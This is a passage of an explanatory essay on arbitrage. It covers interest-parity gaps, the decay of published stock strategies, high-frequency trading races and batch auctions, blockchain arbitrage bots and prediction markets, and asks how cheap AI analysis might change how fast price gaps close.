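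Accominotti, Cen and colleagues (2025), in *Covered Interest Parity*, measured these gaps for 19 currencies with data running to March 2025. Here are the average sizes since the 1960s, regardless of direction:

| Period | Average gap, basis points |
| --- | --- |
| 1963–1972 | 17 |
| 1973–1998 | 26 |
| 1999–2006 | 6 |
| 2007–2009 | 15 |
| 2010–2025 | 16 |

Trading costs account for much of this gap. From 2010 to 2025 the gap exceeded the cost of the cheapest way to trade on it in 23 per cent of observations, one for each currency on each day. The profit averaged 4 basis points across all observations, or about 17 across the profitable ones. These figures are cautious because Accominotti and colleagues assume that traders always pay the full quoted spread.

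Wenxin Du, Alexander Tepper and Adrien Verdelhan argued in 2018 that bank regulation kept the gaps open after the financial crisis. International rules now require a bank to fund at least 3 per cent of its total assets, however safe, with its own capital. If shareholders expect 10 per cent on that capital and borrowing costs 4 per cent, the rule adds 3% × (10% − 4%), or 18 basis points a year, to the cost of the franc trade. That is nearly all of the 20-basis-point gap. Their evidence was that the gaps on short contracts widen sharply when the contracts start to run past the end of a quarter, when many banks report their balance sheets.

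Accominotti and colleagues found a similar effect in 1988–1995, after an earlier tightening of capital rules. The quarter-end gap, relative to other days, was 7 basis points higher in those years than in the rest of their data before 2007. Parity held best from 1999 to 2006, when banks could use their own risk models to set their capital requirements and move assets off their balance sheets. The average gap was nearly three times as large after 2009, although computing had become much cheaper.

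An AI agent has no balance sheet, and the bank that uses it must still meet the capital rule. Predicting the gap takes little analysis anyway. Shin (2026), in *A Three-Variable Benchmark for Post-GFC Covered Interest Parity Deviations*, studied a version of the gap based on government bonds, up to June 2025. Three public numbers accounted for 64 per cent of its variation over time: an index of US financial conditions, the value of the dollar, and the difference between ten-year and two-year US interest rates. The gaps tended to rise when financial conditions tightened, which fits the view that they depend on how much capital banks can spare.

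### Whether AI could lower these costs indirectly

The strongest case for an indirect effect is fund monitoring. If AI agents could check a manager's trades, clients could tell bad luck from lack of skill. Shleifer and Vishny point out that clients who knew their manager was skilled would expect higher returns after a widening gap caused a loss, so they would have no reason to leave. *Hedge funds signaling and optimal lockup* gives an idea of how large the problem is. In its model, fitted to hedge fund data, the average manager of a new fund gives up 146 basis points of return a year to build a reputation. Among managers who survive the first year, the figure falls to 80 basis points.

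Better monitoring might recover much of that, but managers would have to reveal their strategies to their clients' agents, and they keep those strategies secret to prevent imitation. Monitoring would also do little about lenders, who demand repayment when the collateral loses value, however skilled the borrower is. Shleifer and Vishny thought lenders might force as many sales as clients do. Cheap analysis could also help by letting investors from other markets understand a trade quickly enough to step in when the specialists have to sell.

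Longer trading hours would let arbitrageurs react sooner, but currencies already trade around the clock on weekdays, and the parity gaps are still there. Tokenised settlement records ownership on a shared digital ledger, so that payment and delivery can happen at once. US shares already settle one business day after a trade, and at 5 per cent interest, saving that day is worth about 1.4 basis points. Tokenised settlement would not shorten the three months for which a bank has to carry the franc trade, or the wait for the event in a prediction market contract.

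Some of the costs have changed recently, apparently because of regulation. In *CIP violations as functional components of the dynamic cross-currency basis curve*, a Swiss National Bank paper from July, Borner and Sorg (2026) still describe the dollar–franc gap as persistent, but they find that quarter-end distortions have weakened since 2022, which they consider consistent with changes in the rules. AI could still have some effect, for example by helping banks find uses of their balance sheets that need less capital, but that would be hard to separate from the effect of the rules.

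### How common such gaps are

Academics write about cases like Palm because they are extreme, so these cases can't show how often visible gaps stay open. Lamont and Thaler looked for every similar share sale from 1996 to 2000 and found 18. In six of those, the implied value of the rest of the parent company was clearly negative. Lamont and Thaler don't read much into that proportion because the sample is small and comes mostly from the technology boom.

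*Law of One Price Violation in Parent-Subsidiary Relations* (Anderson and Jansen, 2022) reports that share prices implied a negative value for the parent's other businesses at some point in 41 of 130 parent-subsidiary pairs between 1996 and 2019. The count of 41 is probably too high. The paper counts 697 such trading days for 3Com and Palm, nearly three years' worth, but 3Com gave its Palm shares to its own shareholders within five months of Palm's IPO. Lamont and Thaler count 47 such days for the same pair.

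Price gaps are smaller in wider samples. Gagnon and Karolyi, in *The Economic Consequences of the U.S. Supreme Court's Morrison v. National Australia*, studied 1,000 foreign companies whose shares trade both in the United States and at home. In June 2010 the Supreme Court ruled that US securities fraud law does not cover purchases on foreign exchanges. The average price difference between the two versions of a share rose by 37 basis points that day. Part of that rise may not have been mispricing, because the ruling gave the two versions different legal protection. Gaps are even smaller in the most liquid markets. *Tuning in to Frequencies* (2026) describes the gaps between US index options and the positions they can replicate as already tightly compressed.

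## What happened to profitable stock strategies after they were published

The gaps in Palm, Shell and the currency markets stayed open although anyone could see them. Most patterns in share prices are harder to see, and finding one takes a database of company accounts, decades of returns and someone who thinks of the right comparison. Once a journal publishes the pattern, readers no longer have to do most of that work. Publication is therefore the closest historical parallel to a collapse in the cost of analysis.

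Accruals, the part of a company's reported profit that has not yet arrived as cash, are a typical example. Richard Sloan showed in 1996 that companies with high accruals tended to have poor share returns afterwards. A trader could use this by buying the fifth of companies with the lowest accruals and selling short the fifth with the highest. The difference between the two groups' returns is the profit of this long-short strategy before costs.

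### Separating luck from trading

In *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, McLean and Pontiff (2016) rebuilt 97 stock strategies from 80 academic studies and followed them to 2013. They divided each strategy's history into the years the original study covered (about 27 on average), the years between the end of its data and its publication (about 5), and the years after publication (about 13).

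The division helps distinguish three explanations. A researcher who tests many patterns will find some that worked by luck, and the profits from those patterns should vanish as soon as the original data end. If the profit is a reward for risk, it should survive publication, because investors who read about a risk still want payment for bearing it. If the profit comes from a price gap, it should last until traders learn about the gap and then shrink.

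The average strategy earned 58.2 basis points a month in the original data. McLean and Pontiff estimate that returns were 26 per cent lower between the end of that data and publication, and 58 per cent lower after publication. Luck can explain at most the 26 per cent, because some of that drop may come from traders who acted on early drafts. That leaves at least 32 percentage points to be explained by trading by people who learned about the strategy from its publication. When McLean and Pontiff let the post-publication decline depend on the original return, it was about 55 per cent of that return whatever its size.

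They also looked for signs that investors were trading on the published strategies. Trading volume in the shares that the strategies pick was 18.7 per cent higher after publication, after allowing for general growth in volume. Short sellers moved in the direction the papers recommended. The proportion of shares sold short had been 0.14 percentage points higher among the shares to sell than among the shares to buy, and the difference grew to 0.46 points after publication. The short-selling result is weaker evidence than the volume figure, because short selling grew across the whole market in those years and the estimate doesn't adjust for that.

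Publication also changed which strategies made and lost money together. An unpublished strategy's returns moved with those of other unpublished strategies and had almost no relation to those of published ones. After publication, this pattern reversed. The most likely reason is crowding, in which many traders hold the same positions because they use the same method. Funds that trade one published strategy tend to trade others, and they add or withdraw money across all of them together.

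Rewards for risk seem to explain little of the original profits. For *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?*, Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann (2022) read the papers behind 173 published strategies and found that only 20 per cent attributed the profit to risk, while 61 per cent attributed it to mispricing. The strategies attributed to risk lost about 66 per cent of their return after the original data ended, compared with 43 per cent for the others, although they should have held up best if their profits were rewards for risk. The difference is only marginally significant.

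### How long the decline took

McLean and Pontiff estimated the average monthly return at different points after the original data ended:

| Period | Return compared with the original data |
| --- | --- |
| First 12 months after the data end | About the same |
| From then until publication | More than 20 basis points lower |
| First two years after publication | More than 20 basis points lower |
| Third year | 40.8 basis points lower |
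| Fourth year | 43.3 basis points lower |
| Fifth year | 20.5 basis points lower |
| Later years | 33.9 basis points lower |

The estimates for single years are imprecise, and the partial recovery in the fifth year is probably noise. But the drop in the third year suggests that traders took a couple of years to act on a journal article. They could often have read the paper even earlier, because papers typically appeared online about a year before the journal printed them.

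A pattern that Ray Ball and Philip Brown reported in 1968 lasted far longer. Share prices kept drifting upwards for months after a company announced good earnings, and downwards after bad ones. Martineau (2022), in *Rest in Peace Post-Earnings Announcement Drift*, finds that this drift has been absent from large companies' shares since 2006 and has disappeared from the very smallest companies' shares only recently. The drift therefore lasted nearly four decades after publication, even in the shares that are easiest to trade.

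Trading costs explain much of the delay. *Liquidity and Post-Earnings Announcement Drift* (Chordia, Goyal and colleagues) measured the return from buying shares after good earnings news and shorting others after bad news. It was 0.04 per cent a month in the most liquid shares and 2.43 per cent in the least liquid. Trading costs used up 70 to 100 per cent of the strategy's gross profits, so knowing about the drift was of little use to investors.

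According to UCLA Anderson Review, a business school magazine, the drift began to fade in 2001, after US shares had started trading in decimals instead of fractions of a dollar. On most shares, the smallest possible gap between buying and selling prices fell from a sixteenth of a dollar to one cent, or from 31 basis points to 5 on a $20 share. This made electronic trading more profitable, and the drift was gone from large shares within five years.

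### Unpublished strategies decayed too

The average paper in McLean and Pontiff's sample came out in 2000, just before this change. High-speed internet spread in the same years, and company accounts became easier to download. The decline they attribute to publication could therefore come from cheaper trading and computing. To address this, they compared strategies within the same month, which removed the effect of anything that moved the whole market that month. Published strategies still earned 31 basis points a month less than strategies still within the period covered by their original data, a drop equal to 53 per cent of the original return. Strategies that were past that period but not yet published earned 17.9 basis points less, so the further drop after publication was about 13 basis points.

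Chen and colleagues studied what happened to strategies that nobody had published. They mechanically combined 242 items from company accounts and stock market data, such as inventories and long-term debt, into 29,315 ratios and growth rates. For each of 200 published strategies, they kept those whose profits passed a conventional test of statistical significance over the same years as the published paper's data, which left around 6,000 unpublished strategies to compare with each published one.

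After the original data ended, the published strategies kept 53 per cent of their return and the mechanically found ones kept 51 per cent. Returns in both groups followed similar paths, declining over the first five years and then levelling off. The results barely changed when Chen and colleagues kept only ratios that matched the published strategy's original return and statistical strength, and then dropped those whose returns moved with the strategy's.

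As a check, they ran the same search on stock tickers, the short codes that identify shares on an exchange. Each strategy bought companies whose ticker had one letter in a given position and shorted companies with another letter there. The profits of the best ticker strategies disappeared completely after the original data ended, as expected if they came from luck. The half of the profits that survived in the accounting strategies was therefore mostly real.

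In a regression on the published strategies, the return fell by 43 per cent after the original data ended. Once Chen and colleagues allowed for a general drop in all strategies' returns after 2004, the fall specific to the end of each paper's data shrank to 3 per cent, with a standard error of 13. This is hard to reconcile with McLean and Pontiff's comparison of strategies within the same month. The period may explain part of the difference, since that comparison must rely mainly on the 1990s and early 2000s, when some strategies were already in print and others were still within their original data. Chen and colleagues don't claim to have settled the cause. They tried dating the decline by the end of each paper's data, by the arrival of high-speed internet and by whichever date fitted best. Each method put the average break between 2000 and 2004 and estimated that returns fell by about half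 or more, but monthly returns are too noisy to show which date is right.

In *High-Throughput Asset Pricing*, Chen and Dim (2023) built 136,000 strategies from accounting ratios, past returns and tickers, and each year formed a portfolio of the top 1 per cent based on the previous 20 years of data. This portfolio earned about 8.2 per cent a year from 1983 until the mid-2000s and about 2.0 per cent a year after that. Returns also fell for the best 12,610 strategies, and academics had probably written about only a small fraction of those. Chen and Dim conclude that better information technology caused most of the decline.

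Informed traders may also have contributed to the fall in the profits of unpublished strategies. Hedge funds do their own searches and don't publish the results, so they may have been trading on ratios that never appeared in the journals. Publication alone doesn't seem to be enough to eliminate a strategy's profits. Heiko Jacobs and Sebastian Müller found in 2020 that many of the patterns persisted outside the United States, even though traders there could read the same journals. Higher trading costs or tighter limits on short selling could explain that.

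The evidence therefore supports a large decline in returns much better than it supports any particular estimate of how much each cause contributed. McLean and Pontiff attribute at least 32 points of the decline to publication, but if cheaper trading and computing caused most of the decline, the true effect of publication could be well below that.

### From drifts to jumps

The strategies in these studies trade well after companies publish their accounts. A company whose financial year ends in December might publish on 9 March, but academics usually assume that the trader waits until the end of June, which ensures that the information was available. If prices adjust fully in March, the June trader earns nothing. A shrinking return could therefore mean that prices are correcting sooner.

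Ivković and Zekhnini (2026), in *Publication Effect*, studied 34 strategies that use company accounts, with data from 1994 to 2022. In the three days around the first release of a company's figures, the shares a strategy would buy outperformed those it would sell by 18.7 basis points before the strategy was published and by 67.1 afterwards. Before publication, this gap kept growing for months after the release, but after publication it hardly grew beyond the early jump. The average return for a trader who followed the strategies monthly would have fallen from 53.2 to 18.8 basis points.

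After publication, companies that the strategies favoured still reported better earnings than expected, by about the same margin as before. Ivković and Zekhnini infer that publication made it cheaper to identify which accounting figures predict earnings, so investors could react to them straight away. They connect this to Grossman and Stiglitz's model, in which information is costly.

The results vary a lot between strategies and only partly fit the explanation. For the fifth of strategies that best predicted good earnings, the three-day response rose by 182 basis points after publication. For the fifth that predicted poor earnings, it fell by 84 basis points, so the shares bought under these strategies now do worse when the accounts come out. Someone who had read the papers would have no reason to sell those shares. The pattern looks more like the market reacting faster to any earnings news,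 whether or not an academic has written about it. The main regression doesn't control for changes in the market over time, so it can't rule this out. Either way, cheaper analysis seems to have moved the correction from months after disclosure to a few days around it.

A price effect that traders can exploit without accounting analysis has also faded. When a company joins the S&P 500, index funds have to buy its shares, and the price used to jump on the announcement. Robin Greenwood and Marco Sammon found that the average jump fell from more than 7 per cent in the 1990s to less than 1 per cent in the 2010s, even though index funds grew enormously. Traders can often predict which companies will join, so they can buy early and sell to the funds.

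### What remains after trading costs

Most of these returns ignore the cost of trading. In *Zeroing In on the Expected Returns of Anomalies*, Chen and Velikov (2023) subtracted bid-ask spreads from the returns of 204 strategies and allowed for the declines after publication and since the early 2000s. This left an expected return of 4 basis points a month for the average strategy, at most 10 for the strongest, and about 20 for combinations of strategies. These figures still overstate returns, because they leave out trading costs other than the spread.

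On a $1 million position, a profit of 4 basis points a month is $400, which wouldn't pay for much of an analyst's time. It would pay for an AI agent, but the strategy would still be risky. Chen and colleagues put the typical volatility of such a strategy at 350 basis points a month, so an investor would need more than 2,000 years of returns to be reasonably sure that the average profit was not zero.

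Trading costs matter more for strategies that trade often. Robert Novy-Marx and Mihail Velikov found in 2016 that most strategies that replaced less than half of their holdings each month could make money after costs if the trader took care to limit trading, but few faster strategies could.

The returns that survive publication, before trading costs, are mostly in shares that are costly to trade. McLean and Pontiff found higher returns after publication for strategies that concentrate on small companies, shares with wide spreads and shares whose prices swing a lot for company-specific reasons. These strategies had also earned more before publication, so the result doesn't show that their returns declined less. The largest obstacle to trading them was the risk of company-specific price swings, which makes traders reluctant to bet heavily on any one share.

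The results of Chen and colleagues' tests depend heavily on small companies. They ranked their unpublished strategies by returns over the previous 30 years and tracked the group with the strongest returns for another year. When every company was weighted equally, the monthly return fell by 17 per cent, from 59 to 49 basis points. When companies were weighted by market value, it fell by 57 per cent, from 38 to 16. Few large investors could have earned the equal-weighted returns, because they would have had to put as much money into tiny companies as into the largest.

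### How far this carries over to AI agents

Roughly half to two-thirds of the paper return on a typical strategy disappeared over several years after the original data ended, and what remained was mostly too small or too costly to collect. That decline is a reasonable starting estimate for what happens when analysis becomes cheap, but it could be too high or too low. It may be too high because trading costs also fell over those years, and AI agents reduce trading costs much less than analysis costs. The earnings drift lasted a long time, which suggests that free analysis closes few gaps while trading stays expensive.

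It may also be too low, because a journal article gives traders one pattern, while an AI agent can look for thousands that nobody has published. Using only data from 1963 to 1980, a crude search by Chen and colleagues picked out companies' investment, share issues and accruals as predictors of returns. In some cases the best-known papers on these predictors came decades later. On average, the patterns kept their full original return from 1981 to 2004, but after that they earned only about 40 per cent of it.

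The same search is much less profitable now. It needs only a standard database and an ordinary computer, and the low returns since 2004 suggest that enough traders have already done it. AI agents should find more in material that was previously too expensive to analyse, such as the text of company filings, or in companies too small to attract an analyst. But such material may not hold many price gaps, since searching stock tickers was also cheap and found none.

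An agent that tests many strategies also has to allow for luck in the past returns of the ones it picks. Suppose it finds a strategy that earned 60 basis points a month in past data and costs 40 to trade, for an apparent profit of 20. If luck accounts for 26 per cent of that return, the true return is about 44 and the profit is only about 4. If other traders then bring the total decline to 58 per cent, the return falls to about 25 and the agent loses about 15 basis points a month.

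Chen and Dim correct for luck by shrinking each estimated return, much as Da and colleagues do in their best portfolio. Picking the strategies with the best past results without this correction gave nearly the same portfolio performance, but greatly overstated what the strategies would earn. Some stricter methods rejected nearly all of the 136,000 strategies, including thousands that later made money. Even the corrected forecasts were too high after 2004, because they relied on 20 years of returns from a market with less competition. AI agents trained on past prices would have the same problem if other agents were changing the market at the same time.

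Agents would probably act faster than journal readers did. A fund that read about a strategy in 2000 had to rebuild it, test it and persuade clients to back it, and agents could do the first two in hours. If many agents use the same few AI models and the same data, they may also find the same unpublished pattern at about the same time. This would have a similar effect to publication, including a tendency for the strategies to gain and lose together, but investors would have no publication date to alert them that the pattern had become popular.

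Private investors may have an advantage over funds in exploiting the inefficiencies that remain in small companies, because their orders are too small to move the price much and an agent could study companies that no fund would bother with. They would still pay the spread on every trade, though, and at least one of these inefficiencies, the earnings drift, has now disappeared from the smallest shares too.

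## The speed race among trading firms

Published stock strategies took years to fade because traders had to learn about them, test them and pay to trade on them. The simplest price gaps take almost no analysis to find. When one share trades on several exchanges, or a fund and a futures contract track the same index, a short program can spot any mismatch in their prices. It can also check exchange rates. If a euro buys 1.10 dollars and a dollar buys 150 yen, a euro should buy 165 yen. Trading firms automated this work long before AI agents existed.

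### What automation improved

Trading became cheaper as computers replaced people on trading floors. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) reviews earlier research and places most of the fall in costs between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s, when firms measured their speed in thousandths of a second (milliseconds). Firms have since moved to millionths (microseconds) and even billionths (nanoseconds), so investors got most of the savings before most of the spending on extreme speed.

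*Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026) reviews the evidence on market quality. Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld (2011) found that algorithmic trading narrowed bid-ask spreads and made quotes reflect more of the news. Brogaard, Hendershott and Riordan (2014) found that high-frequency traders tend to buy before lasting price rises and trade against temporary errors, which brings prices closer to the right value. High-frequency traders also amplified the sudden crash of May 2010, though they did not start it.

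### From 97 milliseconds to 7

Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, studied one price gap over seven years. A futures contract on the S&P 500 trades in Chicago, and a fund that holds the index's shares trades in New York. Over a minute, the two prices move almost perfectly together. In 2011, the median correlation between their movements was only 0.10 over 10 milliseconds and 0.008 over one millisecond. Whenever one price jumps, the other is briefly out of date, and a fast trader can buy the cheaper asset and sell the other.

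The median price gap between S&P 500 futures in Chicago and an exchange-traded fund tracking the same index in New York lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011. To trade faster, one company spent an estimated $300 million on a straighter cable between the two cities, which cut the round trip from 16 milliseconds to 13, and microwave links soon cut it to 8.5. But the median profit per opportunity stayed at about 0.08 index points, less than a hundredth of one per cent of the index's value, throughout the seven years. The number of opportunities rose and fell with market volatility. Budish and colleagues valued this one trade at about $75 million a year.

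Price gaps can become extremely brief while the profit from them, and the spending to win it, persist. Each jump in the futures price creates a new gap, and someone profits from it however briefly it lasts. An investor who checked the two prices once a second would have seen hardly any gap in either year.

In this trade, analysis costs almost nothing and execution costs little, but a trader who arrives second earns nothing. The profit rule must therefore multiply *q*(*e* − *t*) by the chance of arriving first to give the expected gain. The trader pays for speed whether or not the order arrives first.

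### The sniping game

Sniping, also called latency arbitrage, is when a fast firm trades against a quote that its owner has not had time to update. In Budish and colleagues' model, sniping happens even if every firm sees the news at the same instant.

Ten equally fast firms trade a fund worth $100 a share. One of them acts as market maker, posting prices at which it will buy and sell. It offers 1,000 shares at $100.01 and bids for 1,000 at $99.99. Between one price jump and the next, investors trade 4,000 shares with it and pay it 1 cent a share, so it earns $40.

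Then the futures price jumps, and the fund is now worth $100.05. The market maker sends a message to cancel its offer at $100.01, and the other nine firms send orders to buy at that price. The exchange processes messages one at a time in order of arrival, so each firm has one chance in ten of being first. Nine times out of ten the market maker is too late and sells 1,000 shares at 4 cents a share below their value, losing $40. Its average loss per jump is $36.

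That leaves the market maker $4 per jump. A sniper has a one-in-ten chance of making $40, which is also worth $4 on average, so no firm gains by switching roles. If the charge to investors were below 1 cent, the market maker would earn more as a sniper, and if it were above 1 cent, a sniper would post better quotes and take over the market-making.

All $40 comes from investors, even though nobody in the game has private information. With twenty firms, the charge is still 1 cent and each firm earns $2. If every firm doubles its speed, each firm's odds of winning stay the same, but a firm that falls behind never wins. In the model, firms keep entering the race until their total spending on speed equals what investors pay.

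Sniping also discourages large quotes. If the market maker offered 2,000 shares while investors still traded 4,000, it would have twice as much to lose at each price jump and would have to charge 1.67 cents instead of 1.

### Measuring the races

Ordinary market data cannot show how often this happens, because they record trades, new quotes and successful cancellations but not the failed attempts of traders who lost the race. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill instead used every message between traders and the London Stock Exchange, including the replies telling a trader that the quote had gone or the cancellation had come too late. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, where two of the three worked, used its legal powers to obtain the data. They contain about 2.2 billion messages, covering the 350 largest British companies on 43 trading days in 2015.

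Aquilina and colleagues counted a race when at least two traders acted on the same share at the same price, at least one succeeded and at least one failed. The messages also had to arrive too close together for the second to be a reaction to the first. The exchange typically took about 150 microseconds to answer a message, and the fastest firms needed another 29 to respond, so the window was usually about 180 microseconds.

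By this definition, the average company in the FTSE 100, the index of the 100 largest companies listed in London, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. If messages had arrived at random, only a few pairs a day would have landed so close together. The most common winning margin was 5 to 10 microseconds. In about 4 per cent of races, the first message to arrive lost because tiny random delays inside the exchange's computers reversed the order. Races took up 0.043 seconds of the trading day for the average FTSE 100 share but accounted for 22 per cent of its trading volume. The next 250 companies averaged 70 races a day, and a quarter of them had almost none.

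Six firms accounted for 82 per cent of race wins and 87 per cent of losses, as the model would suggest for a small group of about equally fast rivals. The model fits less well on whose quotes get sniped. An average race had 3.3 participants, so if the owner of the quote were always as fast as its rivals, it should have cancelled in time in about three races in ten, but this happened in only one in ten. Slower firms were supplying many of the quotes. Traders outside the top six supplied 58 per cent of the shares traded in races and took only 20 per cent. Four of the top six took five times as much in races as they supplied.

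The average race was worth about £2 in paper profit, measured by comparing the price paid with the market price ten seconds later. About a fifth of races showed a loss after one second. Total winnings were 0.53 basis points of all trading outside races, which Aquilina and colleagues call a tax on trading. A private investor who buys £10,000 of shares pays about 50 pence of this tax. Its share of trading costs matters more to large investors. The average cost of trading at the posted quotes was just over 3 basis points, so ending the races would have cut it by 17 per cent.

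"Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading 'Arms Race'" estimates that firms make about $5 billion a year from these races in share markets worldwide, with a range of $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion depending on how long a race is assumed to last. The weakest part of the study is its extrapolation to the whole world from nine weeks of 2015 on one exchange. It assumes that race profits have roughly the same relation to trading volume everywhere. In the London data, volume alone explained about 81 per cent of the daily variation in profits. The estimate excludes futures, bonds, currencies and options, where firms race too.

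AI agents are unlikely to win races like these. A language model needs far longer than 10 microseconds to produce a single word, and the leading firms have moved their trading programs from software into hardware. But similar races could develop over price gaps that now take minutes to close. If many agents read the same company announcement at the same moment and reach the same conclusion, the fastest one trades against outdated quotes. Market makers would then have to charge investors for that risk as well.

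### Batch auctions and the Taiwanese experience

Budish and colleagues proposed to end the race with frequent batch auctions, in which the exchange collects orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then matches them all at a single price. In the fund example, the market maker would usually have time to cancel its old offer. If it were too slow, the nine snipers would compete for its 1,000 shares and bid the price up to about $100.05, which they all know the fund is worth. The market maker would lose nothing, and arriving a microsecond earlier would be worth very little.

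Under the proposal, no trade can happen between auctions, so traders must wait for the next auction to act on news that arrives just after one. Aldridge regards this delay as the main drawback, and reports her own model in which traders in a hurry do worse in batch auctions than on ordinary exchanges. European exchanges already run periodic auctions alongside continuous trading. When the European Securities and Markets Authority reviewed them, it found that 99.9 per cent of the orders took their price from a reference price set elsewhere, so the auctions could not have run without continuous markets to produce the prices.

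The largest test of batch auctions came from the Taiwan Stock Exchange, which used them for decades before moving toward continuous trading. It shortened the interval between auctions from 25 seconds to 5 between 2010 and 2014, and *Call Auction Frequency and Market Quality* (Twu and Wang, 2018) found that overall market quality improved. On 23 March 2020 the exchange replaced the auctions with continuous trading.

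Companies that gain from continuous trading reported good results from Taiwan's switch to it. Citadel Securities, a market maker, reported in *Market Lens Continuous Trading vs Frequent Batch Auction* (2022) that spreads fell and that the number of shares on offer at the posted prices more than doubled, rising four- to fivefold for the most liquid shares. The Taiwan Stock Exchange, which earns money from volume, reported nearly 50 per cent more orders and over 80 per cent more trading by value, but the switch came just as the pandemic was unsettling markets everywhere.

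To allow for the pandemic, *On the Effects of Continuous Trading* (Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko, 2021) compares shares in Taiwan's 100 largest companies with similar South Korean shares. Market makers lost more to price moves right after their trades, as the sniping model predicts, and investors paid for this through higher trading costs. The rest of the trading cost, which covers market makers' other expenses and profits, fell, but by less, so trading became more expensive overall. The increase was concentrated in heavily traded shares, and in the least traded third the two effects cancelled out. Volume also rose, and Indriawan and colleagues think most of the increase came from latency arbitrage. Some measures of price accuracy improved, some worsened and others didn't change.

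Lee and colleagues (2026), whose study Aldridge summarises, found that shares in small and medium-sized companies became easier to trade and more accurately priced after the switch, while the pricing of large companies' shares became only marginally more accurate. Fast traders took more of the benefit, and private investors in the smaller companies lost more than before.

The findings of the two academic studies are more consistent than their conclusions suggest. Continuous trading seems to have helped shares that few people trade, where waiting for the next auction is a real drawback, and to have done little good or some harm in the busiest shares, where sniping is most common. Neither study tests the proposal by Budish and colleagues, because Taiwan's auctions ran every five seconds rather than every tenth of a second, and the longer delay is much worse for someone with urgent news.

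Exchanges have little reason to try the shorter interval, because they charge by volume and races produce a lot of it. By 2021, Cboe was the only American operator with permission to run batch auctions, on one of its smaller exchanges and alongside continuous trading.

### When an attempt costs almost nothing

Speed is expensive, which limits how many firms can race. Where each attempt costs almost nothing, traders can instead send enormous numbers of them and hope one lands at the right moment. This practice led to a dispute at Eurex, a German derivatives exchange. Global Trading's *Eurex denies getting swamped by "corrupted" messages as HFT dispute escalates* describes how firms send the beginning of an order before they know whether they want to trade, then withdraw it nanoseconds later if the news doesn't arrive. Mosaic Finance, a French trading firm, accuses rivals of sending millions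 of malformed fragments a second to get around a limit of 30,000.

The advantage would be about 3.2 nanoseconds, roughly the time light takes to travel a metre. Mosaic estimates that its rivals have made hundreds of millions of dollars from the trick, according to the *Wall Street Journal* report quoted in Slashdot's *High-Speed Traders Are Feuding Over a Way To Save 3.2 Billionths*. Mosaic lost money competing with these firms, and Eurex calls its claims baseless. But Eurex has since changed how it counts messages, and trade sources told Global Trading that the change effectively bans the trick.

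Public blockchains give a clearer view because they record failed attempts. Base is a low-cost network built on Ethereum, where people swap digital tokens in automated pools. When a swap moves the price in one pool, a bot can profit by trading between that pool and another. Pending swaps on Base are private, so a bot can't see the opportunity before the swap goes through. Instead, it repeatedly sends transactions that check prices in dozens of pools and trade only if there is a profit.

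Flashbots' *MEV and the Limits of Scaling* (MEV is the blockchain term for profits that depend on the order of transactions) examined one such bot in 2025. A successful trade earned it $0.12 and cost $0.02 in fees. For each success, the bot sent about 350 transactions that found nothing. Together they used about 650 times the computing capacity that a simple trade between two pools needs.

Between November 2024 and February 2025, Base increased its capacity by more than 70 per cent, and bots that only checked prices took almost all of the increase. On OP Mainnet, a similar network, such bots used 57 per cent of the capacity and paid 9 per cent of the fees. Two operators accounted for over 80 per cent of this traffic on Base, so the market had few competitors even though attempts were nearly free. Flashbots builds auctions in which bots can bid for a place right behind a swap, and its article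 recommends them as the solution.

Cheaper attempts can increase the waste. Suppose a gap is worth 12 cents to the bot whose transaction lands first. If each attempt costs a tenth of a cent, the bots as a group break even at 120 attempts. At a hundredth of a cent, they break even at 1,200. They spend up to 12 cents in both cases, but the network has to process ten times as many transactions in the second.

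Base later tried two remedies. From July 2025 it published its transactions in instalments every 200 milliseconds within a two-second cycle. *To Wait or To Probe* (Wu and Öz), a study of arbitrage on Base from June 2025 to February 2026, found that bots that scan many pools fell from 63 to 25 per cent of active bots in the weeks around the change. However, the remaining ones sent over four times as many failed transactions each, so the total stayed at around 70 million over four weeks. But they scanned fewer pools per attempt, which reduced the capacity they used. Over the whole period, 21.4 million arbitrage trades succeeded and 985.6 million attempts failed, or 46 failures for each success. The failures used 21 per cent of Base's capacity and the successes 1.3 per cent.

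The second remedy was a minimum fee, which Base introduced in December 2025 and then raised in steps. Category Labs' *Blockspace Under Pressure* reports that the share of capacity going to speculative attempts fell from about 26 per cent to below 9 per cent, while other use held steady or grew. The bots that survived had opportunities valuable enough to cover the cost of many failed attempts. Wu and Öz caution that some of the fee increases coincided with quiet markets, which would have reduced the traffic anyway.

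Flashbots feared that bots would absorb whatever capacity a network added. Category Labs built a model in which bots enter until another attempt would be unprofitable, and found that they absorb all the added capacity only when capacity grows faster than ordinary use. If the two grow together, the bots' share rises at first and then levels off, because their profits depend on how much other people trade.

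AI agents could produce the same traffic in any market where checking a price or placing an order is free for the user but costs the operator money. An agent that can look at a thousand listings for a cent has no reason to look at only the promising ones. The Base figures suggest that even a very small charge per attempt would stop most of this traffic. The charge would also make it more expensive for agents to trade on very small price gaps, so some of those gaps would stay open.

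## Prediction markets: arbitrage that needs reading and logic

In prediction markets, the hard part of arbitrage is often finding which prices are linked, whereas the programs in a speed race compare prices that their programmers already know to be linked. Polymarket and Kalshi, the two best-known prediction markets, list contracts on elections, sport, weather and other events. Each contract has settlement rules in ordinary English, and someone has to read them to see that two contracts must pay out together. Language models have made that reading cheap, so these markets offer the best live test of which price gaps survive when analysis costs little.

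### A basket that pays a dollar

On Polymarket, which settles its trades on a public blockchain, a yes-or-no question has a YES contract that pays $1 if the event happens and a NO contract that pays $1 if it doesn't. Anyone can exchange $1 for one of each, or exchange the pair back for $1. A question with several possible answers, such as who will win an election, has a YES and a NO contract for each answer.

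Suppose Adams, Baker and Clark are the only candidates in an election, and their YES contracts sell for 50, 30 and 15 cents. Buying one of each costs 95 cents. Exactly one contract will pay $1, so the buyer makes 5 cents whoever wins.

Several costs limit what a trader can make from the 5 cents. A trader can buy only as many baskets as the scarcest contract allows, so if sellers offer 500 Adams contracts but only 60 Clark contracts, the most the trader can make is $3. The trader also has to place three separate orders, and if the Clark price jumps to 22 cents after the first two go through, the basket costs $1.02. The money is also tied up until the election. At 5 per cent interest, a six-month wait costs 2.4 cents per basket, and a wait of a little over a year uses up the whole gain.

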